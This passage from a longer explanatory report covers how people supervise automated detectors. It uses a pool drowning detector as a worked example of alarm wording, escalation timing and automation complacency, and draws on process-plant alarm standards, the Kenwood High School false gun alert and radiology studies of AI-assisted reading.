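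Trust in a detector's negative results may also grow with its reliability. One version of Zhou's baggage aid hid every image it judged safe. Students whose aid was right 70% of the time trusted this version least, while those with the 90% aid rated it above the other two. Even at 90%, it would still have hidden about one forbidden item in ten. Most of these rating differences were not statistically significant.

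Wiczorek and Meyer's measure of reliance could test omission trust directly. They measured how much more evidence people needed before rejecting a product when an aid showed a green "pass" signal than when they worked alone. Researchers could adapt this for a pool by showing lifeguards the same clips with no detector and with a silent one, and telling some of them the miss rate. If silence made both groups equally slow to act, that would support Karraz and Shahin's claim.

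### How far silence should lower suspicion

Some reassurance from silence is justified. Suppose a lifeguard at the example pool notices a swimmer who looks wrong and thinks there is a 10% chance that the swimmer is drowning. The detector is silent. It misses 20% of drownings, so d is 0.20. If it never gave false alarms, it would always be silent for a safe swimmer, and the chance of drowning would now be:

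0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.022

The detector's silence lowers the chance from 10% to about 2.2%. The value of d should be the miss rate for this swimmer at this place and moment, which may be much higher than the average. The table uses the earlier illustrative miss rates for clear conditions and glare.

| Situation | Chance of silence if the swimmer is drowning | Chance of drowning after silence |
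|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 15% | 1.6% |
| Average conditions | 20% | 2.2% |
| Glare | 65% | 6.7% |
| Detector cannot see the swimmer | 100% | 10% |

The detector gives no alarm for a swimmer it can't see, whether or not the swimmer is drowning, so its silence provides no information about that swimmer. The lack of an alarm is also uninformative for the first 15 seconds after a swimmer goes still, because no alarm could arrive that soon. A lifeguard who checks the watch during that time and sees no alarm should be exactly as worried as before.

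Even 2.2% is a one in 46 chance that someone is drowning. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the textbook rule was to sound the alarm at one in a million. A lifeguard should therefore never take the detector's silence as a reason to leave a worrying swimmer unchecked. At most, silence can help the lifeguard decide which of two worrying swimmers to check first, if the detector can see both equally well.

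### Wording the messages

The screen should never display "safe" or "all clear", because the detector can't confirm that people are safe. It shouldn't show a green light either, since that implies much the same thing. When there is no alert, the display should show the limits of the detector's coverage. A map of the pool can permanently shade the areas that no camera covers and mark any area where the view has become poor. The display should also show when the detector last found a test dummy, because a detector that has stopped working gives no alerts either.

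The lifeguard's watch can fail in the same way. The detector should send it a signal every few seconds, and the watch should vibrate and show a fault if it misses several in a row. The watch has to raise this warning itself because the detector can't send one over a lost connection.

The display should give the known miss rate as a count, such as "missed 20 of 100 staged drownings". The example detector's 99.5% reliability figure is also true, but showing it instead would hide the misses.

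An experiment with face photographs suggests that quoting a high accuracy figure can make people worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI's advice was right for about 93% of pairs in every condition, but the researchers told participants that it was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. When the advice was wrong, the fitted results imply that a typical participant was right about 73% of the time under the 95% label, 79% under the 70% label and 80% with no figure. When the advice was right, the label made almost no difference. Overall performance did not differ clearly between the three labels, so publishing a detector's miss rate may help only a little, but it is unlikely to do the harm that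 a high accuracy figure can.

An alert should state definite facts. In the breast X-ray experiment, volunteers missed the fewest cancers when the message said "cancer present" and appeared only on suspicious images. "Drowning" would be false on almost every alert at a pool, but "swimmer not moving" can be both definite and true. These examples are invented:

| Message | Bad version | Good version |
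|---|---|---|
| Alert | "Possible incident detected. Confidence 83%. Tap for details." | "LOOK: lane 4, deep end. Swimmer under water, not moving for 15 seconds." A picture follows. |
| Silent screen | A green tick and "Pool safe. AI monitoring active." | "Keep scanning. No camera covers the steps or the north corner. Last dummy test passed 06:40 today. Missed 20 of 100 staged drownings." |
| Fault | "Camera 6 error." | "CANNOT SEE lanes 1 to 3, deep end, since 15:52. Watch this area yourself. Alarms may still sound here." |

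The good silent screen is too long for a watch and belongs on a panel beside the lifeguard's chair. The alert has to fit on the watch and give the location first, because the lifeguard may look up before reading the rest. The fault message should stay visible until the view returns. Because people soon stop noticing a message that is always there, a change in the affected area should trigger a new vibration.

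## Escalating an alarm to someone who can act in time

A clear alert doesn't help if the lifeguard who receives it is treating a nosebleed in the first-aid room. Before the example pool's detector is switched on, the owner has to decide who must act on each alarm, how long they have and who takes over if they don't respond. Refineries and chemical plants had to settle the same questions long ago, because a control room can have thousands of different alarms and only one or two people to answer them.

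### Giving every alarm an action

In a process plant, a signal counts as an alarm only if somebody has to act on it soon. The American standard on alarm systems, ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as an indication to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as VanCamp explains in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*. A particular person on each shift should be responsible for responding. If an alarm goes to "staff", each of them can assume a colleague is dealing with it.

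Engineers apply this definition through a review called rationalisation. For each alarm, a team records what causes it, what happens if nobody acts, what the operator should do, how long the operator has and how urgent the alarm is. If nobody can name an action, the team deletes the alarm. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineering body based in Britain, recommends including experts from several disciplines and asking operators which alarms help.

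The example pool's record for its main alarm might look like this. The times are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Swimmer under water and not moving |
| Causes | Faint, heart attack, exhaustion; also breath-holding and play |
| Consequence if nobody acts | Brain damage or death within minutes |
| Action | Look at the place shown. Go in unless the swimmer is clearly all right. |
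| Time available | 50 seconds from the alarm to reaching the swimmer |
| Who acts | The lifeguard on duty; the duty manager as backup |
| Priority | High |

The other messages from the supplier's software need the same treatment. The lifeguard can respond to a warning that the cameras can't see the deep end by moving there or closing it. A low watch battery needs replacing within the hour, so it can be a low-priority alarm. A message that the pool has passed 80 swimmers might interest the manager, but if the lifeguard does nothing differently, it belongs on a wall panel or in a log. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of the influential industry guide EEMUA 191, likewise treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms.

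An alarm that nobody can act on should be kept if the consequence is severe and the response is missing only because nobody has arranged one. For example, if a drowning detector sends its alarms to an empty building after closing time, a child who climbs the fence can still drown. The owner then needs a better fence or someone on call nearby.

An alarm's priority normally depends on how bad the consequence is and how little time there is to prevent it. VanCamp warns against assuming that every later safeguard will fail too, because that makes almost any alarm look critical. At a pool, a flat watch battery could lead to a death if the lifeguard also looked away and no swimmer noticed. But labeling the battery warning "high" priority would make the same label on the drowning alarm less useful.

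A team can check changes to its alarm settings before making them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests taking the past month or year of alarms and working out what operators would have received under the new settings. Pool staff can do this with their alarm log in an afternoon, although the log can't show whether the changes would have caused any misses.

### How many alarms one person can handle

EEMUA's guide, ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 give benchmarks for the number of alarms an operator receives. The IChemE Safety Centre collects the main ones from the guide's third edition (2013) and the 2016 version of ISA-18.2.

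| Measure for one operator's desk | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. It is usually defined as starting when more than ten new alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five do. The benchmarks also include a suggested split of about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high, so that a high-priority alarm stands out.

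The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the target of one alarm in ten minutes by the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the readings recover. EEMUA first published such benchmarks in 1999, and the two standards built on them in 2009 and 2014. According to VanCamp, who sat on the ISA-18.2 committee, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies involved. They don't come from experiments that measured where people start to fail, and VanCamp says more research on operators is needed to confirm them.

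Many plants seem to fall well short of the targets. VanCamp, who managed alarm products for the control system supplier Emerson, says that peaks of more than 250 alarms in ten minutes are common in poorly performing systems, and that in many control systems as few as ten sources produce about 80% of all alarms. These are observations from the trade and don't show what share of plants meet the targets.

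The example pool would easily pass the first test, because five false alarms in a ten-hour day average 0.08 every ten minutes. But that benchmark measures workload, and a lifeguard who has never received a true alarm may stop believing the alarms long before there are too many to handle. The priority benchmark doesn't suit the pool either, because a drowning alarm is always urgent. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that its figures describe large plants with central control rooms and that other sites should adapt them.

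Three alarms at once can be a flood for a lone lifeguard. The example pool's 60-second limit leaves the lifeguard 20 seconds to find out which alarm is real. If the first alarm takes ten seconds to check and each later one takes seven, the lifeguard finishes the second check after 17 seconds and the third after 24, so help arrives too late if the third alarm is the real one. A class of children practising floating could set off several alarms together, even though five alarms a day would almost never coincide if they came at random.

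### The Milford Haven flood

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. As operators tried to bring the plant back under control, a valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not drain from, then overfilled part of the flare system, which burns off excess gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded some five hours after the storm. The explosion and fires injured 26 people, none seriously.

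The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. It found that in the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. There were too many alarms, they were poorly prioritised, and the displays didn't give an overview of what was happening.

A desk can have a flood this large and still meet the target for its average alarm rate. Suppose it receives 275 alarms in 11 minutes and none for the rest of two days. It averages 0.95 alarms per ten minutes, which meets the target. It would also meet the target for time spent in flood, because 11 minutes is less than 0.1% of a month and the limit is 1%, or about seven hours. Of the three measures in the table, only the highest number of alarms in any ten minutes would exceed its target, at about 250 against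 ten.

VanCamp describes a milder case, a performance report in which alarms averaged 16.5 an hour, just below the site's threshold for action. But a timeline showed long stretches with far more alarms than an operator could manage.

Alarm floods tend to happen in emergencies because one fault sets off many alarms. When a pump stops, the operator may receive separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report by the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, describes the same problem in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Alarms came faster than the operators could respond, and nothing distinguished the critical ones. Operators who expect such floods may switch the alarms off, as drillers did before a fatal gas-well blowout in Oklahoma in 2018.

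The software should group alarms by cause. If a network switch fails at a pool with nine cameras, nine separate "cannot see" messages could bury a drowning alarm that arrived just before. The lifeguard would learn more from a single message, "CANNOT SEE the whole pool". The software should also keep any unanswered drowning alarm at the top of the screen, whatever arrives after it.

### A time budget in seconds

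The example pool needs a finer breakdown of its 60 seconds to decide when to call for more help. These times are illustrative averages.

| Step | Seconds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Set-off: the detector waits to be sure the swimmer is still | 10 | 10 |
| Delivery: the alarm reaches the watch | 5 | 15 |
| Noticing: the lifeguard feels the buzz and reads the place | 3 | 18 |
| Locating: the lifeguard finds the swimmer and decides | 7 | 25 |
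| Reaching: the lifeguard gets to the swimmer | 25 | 50 |

The ten seconds to spare are less comfortable than they look, because each step sometimes takes longer than average. Suppose the standard deviations of the five steps are 3, 2, 2, 4 and 6 seconds. If the steps vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(9 + 4 + 4 + 16 + 36) = 8.3 seconds

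If the total follows a bell curve, it will exceed 60 seconds about 11% of the time. To bring this down to 5%, the owner would have to cut the average from 50 seconds to about 46. Moving the lifeguard's chair closer to the deep end might be enough, and would cost less than new software.

The owner should time these steps with real staff during an ordinary session and include the slow attempts in the results. In a supplier's demonstration, the lifeguard knows that an alarm is coming, so the measured time leaves out most of the time needed to notice it. The steps may also slow down together. On a crowded afternoon, lifeguards take longer both to find a swimmer and to reach them, so late rescues will be more common than this calculation suggests.

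### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder sets out who receives an alarm first, how long the system waits for an answer, who receives it next and what happens automatically if nobody answers. The wait, or time-out, has to leave the second person enough time to act:

longest time-out = time limit − set-off time − time the backup needs

At a plant, the first operator often has plenty of time to respond before the system must alert a second. If a tank will overflow ten minutes after its alarm sounds and the second operator needs four minutes to close the valve, the system can wait up to six minutes before escalating.

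The example pool doesn't leave enough time to wait for the lifeguard's answer before calling a backup. Suppose the backup is a duty manager at reception who is trained in rescue. The manager needs 5 seconds to receive the alarm, 3 to notice it, 7 to locate the swimmer on a screen and 30 to get there, or 45 in all. Help must reach the swimmer within 60 seconds, and 10 of those pass before the alarm sounds, so the time-out can last at most 5 seconds. But the lifeguard needs 15 seconds to receive the alarm, look and answer. If the system waited that long before calling the manager, the manager would reach the swimmer after 70 seconds.

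The pool therefore has to alert both people at once and use the time-out for something faster.

| Seconds after the swimmer goes still | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | The detector sends the alarm to the lifeguard and the manager |
| 25 | The manager sets off. If the lifeguard hasn't answered, a loudspeaker announces the emergency and its location to everyone at the pool |
| 55 | The manager reaches the swimmer, unless the lifeguard has cancelled the alarm |
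| 60 | If the swimmer is still motionless and nobody has cancelled, the system calls an ambulance |

No machine at this pool can lift a swimmer out of the water, so if lifeguards don't answer an alarm, the system calls for help over the loudspeaker. The nearest person is often another bather, as in the Perth rescue. If lifeguards leave 2% of the five daily false alarms unanswered, the loudspeaker will make a needless announcement about once every ten days. At 10%, it will make one every other day, and bathers may start to ignore it.

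The benefit of the escalation ladder also depends on how many alerts the lifeguard leaves unanswered. Suppose the manager and the loudspeaker together fail to bring help for one in five unanswered alerts, and the lifeguard misses 30% of the drownings that the detector misses. If the lifeguard leaves 2% of true alerts unanswered, the ladder cuts the total miss rate only from 7.6% to 6.3%. If 10% go unanswered, as plant engineers assume, it cuts the rate from 14.0% to 7.6%. A lifeguard working without the detector misses 10% of drownings, so in the second case the detector makes the pool safer only if the ladder is in place.

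These figures assume that the backup fails independently of the lifeguard. A failed wireless network would silence both the watch and the manager's phone, so the loudspeaker needs its own cable. When two people receive an alarm, each can also leave the response to the other. The manager should therefore set off unless a cancellation arrives, without first asking whether the lifeguard has responded.

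When a lifeguard answers an alarm by pressing "going", the loudspeaker should stop, but the detector should keep watching the swimmer, and the ambulance call should still go out at 60 seconds if nothing has changed. The lifeguard may press the button out of habit and then lose sight of the swimmer. Control rooms usually have a similar safeguard, where acknowledging an alarm silences the sound but the light stays on until the reading returns to normal.

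IOGP concludes from Three Mile Island that plant safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. HSE reached much the same conclusion about Milford Haven. A plant can follow this advice by adding an automatic trip, but a pool mostly can't, because a rescue needs people. Its escalation ladder can only make it less likely that everyone fails at once.

### When to skip the human check

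Having a reviewer check each alert is worthwhile only if the check leaves enough time to act, and the time slow checks take matters more than the average time.

In the earlier example, a reviewer who took five seconds over each alert made a lower threshold worthwhile, cutting the total miss rate from 7.6% to 6.1%. Suppose five seconds is only the average, and one review in ten takes longer than the ten seconds to spare. True alerts in those slow reviews arrive too late, and the total miss rate rises to 8.5%, which is worse than the original 7.6%. The supplier could truthfully advertise an average of five seconds in either case.

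The owner should skip checking an alarm if the check would use up the time to act. When a car is two seconds from hitting a pedestrian, there is no time to consult anybody, and even the one second that Uber's software waited before braking was too long. A forklift or robot arm should also stop first, and someone can investigate afterwards.

The harm of a needless response matters too. Asking a lifeguard to look at lane 4 takes a few seconds of attention, so the alarm doesn't need to be checked first, even when there is time. Sending armed police to a school can get someone killed, so a review of a minute or so is worthwhile, even though a real attacker could use that minute.

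The system can often take the harmless steps immediately and check before taking the dangerous one. A pool can alert the lifeguard immediately while a remote reviewer looks at the same pictures. The reviewer then decides only whether to call an ambulance. A school can lock its outside doors while reviewers study the image. The designer must also decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. At a pool, the alert should go through with the label "not reviewed", because otherwise a drowning could be missed when nobody answers.

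### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Armed police came to Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, even though reviewers had rejected the alarm, which was falsely triggered by a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of these events on the evening of 20 October.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's gun detector issues an alert |
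| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The review worked as planned and took two minutes at most. Under the district's procedure, its safety staff decide whether an alert is real, and only they notify the police. Other administrators, including the principal, receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The principal therefore received an urgent message about a gun but had no assigned action. A plant rationalising its alarms would not have kept such a message as an alarm, because it required no action from the recipient.

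Maryland's Inspector General for Education found in a November 2025 report that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. Three people made the decision, so as many as 12 others received an alarm they were not supposed to act on.

The inspector general also found out how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Someone zooming in this way on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal then tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

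By then the message left out most of the alert's history. The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like something a witness has seen. They could not have known from that description that the report came from a camera, or that an official in their own department had helped to reject the alert 17 minutes earlier.

This unofficial route would also have been a slow way to report a real gun, since police arrived 19 minutes after the alert. If the reviewers had confirmed a gun at 7:06 and called the police themselves, officers who took the same six minutes could have arrived at about 7:12.

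The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having all recipients view alerts in the same format through Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training executive staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police. Training alone would be a weak remedy, because a trained principal can still miss a message hidden behind an enlarged picture. The district told investigators it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

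Accounts differ on what caused the false alert. Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand had triggered it, and that the system showed no bias because it detects only objects, not race or gender. The family of Taki Allen, the student holding the bag, still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule this out. A detector that ignores race can still make more mistakes about objects in darker hands if the contrast is poorer or its training images included fewer darker hands. Settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates for darker and lighter hands.

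### The lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other current and former students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. *AI technology identified teen's bag of Cool Ranch Doritos as gun* (Ward, 2026) reports that the school district had no comment and that the police said they could not discuss pending litigation. No court has yet tested the allegations.

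The students' lawyers blame people as well as software. According to *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's page on the case, Omnilert's own reviewers first missed the error and passed the alert on. The principal later sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that it was still active, and the officer forwarded it. If this is right, the screenshot explains much of what followed, because cancelling an alert doesn't change a screenshot of it.

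The press release, *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), adds that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. If high-scoring alerts were no more reliable than the rest, the true probability was below 1%, and the displayed 90% gave the principal a strong but mistaken reason to act.

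The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's detector or similar ones until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

### Cancelling an alarm everywhere

A cancellation must reach everyone who received the alert, including anyone a recipient passed it on to. This gets harder as more people receive the alert. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police. About 15 of every 1,000 cancelled alerts would lead to a needless armed response if each alert had 15 recipients, compared with about three if each had three. A district that has received thousands of alerts needs the rate of needless responses to be very low.

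Sending the alert to fewer people is therefore the simplest protection. Those who have no decision to make can wait for the reviewers' verdict, which took two minutes at Kenwood. Everyone else should get the alert as a live page instead of a picture, so that a cancellation covers the image in large letters, even when someone has zoomed in. The system should ask each recipient to confirm the cancellation and show the reviewers which recipients haven't. At Kenwood, that would have given the reviewers 11 minutes to phone the principal.

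A forwarded alert needs a link back to the original, such as a number that anyone reporting the alert must quote so that a police dispatcher can look up its status. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers learn when a call began with an AI alert. These steps would delay help by seconds in a real emergency, but they would probably have stopped the response at Kenwood.

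The group also recommends that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule needs an exception, because reviewers can be wrong too. A teacher who sees a gun in a corridor must be able to call the police at once, whatever the reviewers decided about a camera image. The teacher should say that they saw the gun in person, because a sighting is new evidence, unlike a forwarded alert.

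At the example pool, the lifeguard's "swimmer fine" button has to cancel the alert to the manager, the loudspeaker alarm and the ambulance call together. A mistaken press would call off every other rescuer, so the button should work only after the lifeguard has had time to look, and only for the swimmer who triggered the alarm. If that swimmer stays motionless for another ten seconds, the detector should sound again and send the new alarm to everyone who received the cancellation.

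## Keeping human supervisors watching

When the detector misses a drowning, no alarm sounds to start the escalation ladder, so the swimmer depends on the lifeguard still scanning the water. At the example pool, where all the figures are illustrative, the detector does net harm if the lifeguard misses more than 42% of the drownings that the detector misses (h′ in the break-even sum). Experiments with students, pilots and radiologists give some idea of how high that rate can go and what might keep it down.

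### Complacency in flight simulators

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first study to measure how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

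After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose software varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. The drop in detection seems to come from combining constant reliability with other work that needs attention.

Real detectors fail much less often than the software in that experiment, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the software fail only once. People who were also steering and managing fuel noticed this failure less often than malfunctions that occurred without automation, and they were more likely to notice it in the first ten minutes of the session than in the last ten. People who only monitored the same display did equally well early and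 late. A third group with a simpler, duller watching task got worse with time, so giving supervisors nothing else to do does not fully prevent missed failures.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people became worse at noticing the failures of highly reliable automation as its reliability rose. A better detector can therefore bring less benefit than its test results suggest. If the example pool's detector missed 10% of drownings instead of 20%, but the lifeguard missed 60% of those instead of 30%, the share of drownings missed by both would still be 6%.

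### Events the aid did not flag

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a reading became abnormal or the aircraft passed a marked point. They all faced the same events, but half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right.

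| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, of the 88 events it announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid still improved overall scores because it was right so often, so an owner who looked only at those scores would conclude that it had no drawbacks.

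On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they were not trusting it blindly. Knowing that a detector makes mistakes is evidently not enough to keep people checking.

Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Some worked in pairs, with the second person helping to monitor while doing multiplication problems. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The training ranged from telling students that they could check the aid's instructions to explaining omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

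None of these remedies reduced omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Explaining the errors did reduce commissions, from 3.84 out of six with the ordinary training to 2.59. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction reminds people of their training, while a missed event gives them no cue. The two kinds of error therefore need separate remedies.

### Why attention drifts away

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both errors by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give more attention to those where it seems to make a difference. Each check of the automation that finds nothing wrong makes another seem less worthwhile. Because failures are rare, checking less usually does them no harm, which encourages them to check even less. They may also look in the right place but fail to take in what they see.

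A simple model shows how reasonable this can feel. Suppose each look at the water costs an amount of effort c, drownings begin at a rate λ, and each second of delay in noticing one costs k. Looking every T seconds costs c ÷ T in effort, plus λ × k × T ÷ 2 for the average delay. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2c ÷ (λ × k))

If the detector finds 80% of drownings, only one-fifth still depend on the lifeguard, so λ falls by a factor of five and the best interval between scans grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A lifeguard who used to scan the pool every 10 seconds would now scan it every 22.

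At the example pool, the lifeguard has to notice a still swimmer within about 28 seconds to reach them in time. That allows an average of 2.8 looks at the old interval, but only 1.25 at the new one. If each look has a 44% chance of missing the swimmer, and misses are independent, the lifeguard's overall miss rate rises from 10% to about 36%. Most of the margin below 42% is gone, even though the lifeguard hasn't been careless by the formula's standard. The formula is wrong here because it treats every second of delay as equally harmful, while a drowning swimmer's chances fall sharply after a certain point.

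The psychologist Neville Moray objected to much of the complacency research, arguing that people are complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would. That is a fair reason not to blame a lifeguard who checks that often, but a swimmer can still drown between checks. This suggests that the owner should set the scanning interval instead of leaving each lifeguard to judge how often scanning is worthwhile.

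The attention account also explains why experience and instruction help only partly. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it. After years of uneventful work with a good detector, a lifeguard has more reason to expect to find nothing on the next look. Telling lifeguards to stay alert doesn't change that expectation or reduce the other work competing for their attention.

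### Wrong advice and missing advice

Much of the commonly cited evidence on AI and automation bias concerns errors of commission. The best-known example is a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

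Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested how an AI's false marks on brain scans affect radiologists. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without an AI that marked bulges in arteries, and half the scans contained at least one false mark. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked places as certainly clear 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

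Neither experiment shows how many hazards people miss when the AI marks nothing. In the aneurysm study, readers worked about a quarter faster with the AI and found more of the real aneurysms, but the researchers had chosen scans to test the AI's true and false marks, not its misses. Many readers assumed the makers had tuned the AI to find nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss.

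*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested AI misses directly. Ten mammogram readers from the NHS, Britain's public health service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases while cameras tracked their eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they read the cases first without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool correctly marked cancer in 26 cases and missed it in 14. It put false marks on another 14 cases and correctly left six unmarked.

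| What the AI did | Readers' median result without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | Found 71% of the cancers | Found 39% |
| Marked a false cancer | Correctly cleared 21% of the cases | Correctly cleared 39% |

Readers missed about twice as many of these cancers with the AI as without it. Because the comparison used the same cancers, their difficulty can't explain the change. The AI's false marks did not harm readers' performance in this way. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that readers looked at false marks only briefly and dismissed them more often than they had dismissed suspicious-looking areas when reading without the AI. An evaluation that tested only false marks would have made these readers appear resistant to automation bias.

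The study is small, and the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, far more than an owner should accept. Still, the study comes closer than any other to measuring h′ in professionals. Their miss rate on the cancers the AI missed rose from 29% to 61%. If h′ rose by the same factor in the earlier illustrative glare example, from 21% before the lifeguard relaxes, it would reach about 44%, just above the break-even value.

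An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had less worrying results. Radiologists reading 150 mammograms distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with AI. According to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a report on the study, they looked at a smaller area of the breast but found a similar share of the cancers. Looking at less is efficient when the AI's marks are right, but the overall average can't show what happens when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

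### Readers who overrule the AI

Some radiologists treat an AI's opinion more sceptically than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reader had marked suspicious areas. The first reader was either the AI or one of five other radiologists, assigned at random. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected the error were about twice as high if the AI had made it. Telling the second readers who the first reader was also raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

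This is good evidence that people don't always defer to machines, but most of the extra corrections were of false positives. Across AI and human first readers, second readers removed 193 of 394 false positives but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed.

Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. The final detection rate was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a person did, and the 13 dismissals are enough to explain the gap. The AI raised many false alarms at the threshold used, which may have led the radiologists to doubt it. A lifeguard could likewise dismiss alerts readily and still be poor at noticing swimmers the detector misses.

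### Rare targets are easy to miss

People also miss rare targets when no automation is involved. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, asked 141 students to find a T among shapes resembling an L. The students' hit rate minus their false-alarm rate was 0.56 when half the displays contained a T and 0.40 when one in ten did. Students who searched longer before deciding that no T was present did better, which suggests that people miss rare targets partly because they give up too soon.

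*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows a related pattern in professionals. Radiologists reread 758 mammograms from routine screening, where cancer is rare. Half of the 758 were cancer cases. The table gives their results after discussion, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

| Setting | Cancers found | Healthy cases cleared | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
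| Test without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Test with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |

Radiologists found more cancers in the test than in routine screening, mainly because they called more cases suspicious. Their d′, a measure of how well they told cases with cancer from cases without it, was lower in the test, though the test may have been harder in other ways. Adding the AI, which its operators had set for routine screening, made readers less willing to call cases suspicious again. Their d′ improved, but they missed 39 cancers they had found without the AI and found only 16 they had missed. Any staged test with frequent hazards will probably overstate how many hazards the same people notice on an ordinary day.

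With a detector, lifeguards even more rarely have to notice an incident without an alert. At the example pool, this happens once every ten years instead of every two. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe describes the opposite effect in breast cancer screening, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If an AI safely removed half of all mammograms because they looked normal, the cancer rate among the rest would double from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Pools can't do the same, because nobody can remove the safe swimmers from the lifeguard's view.

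### Skills that may fade

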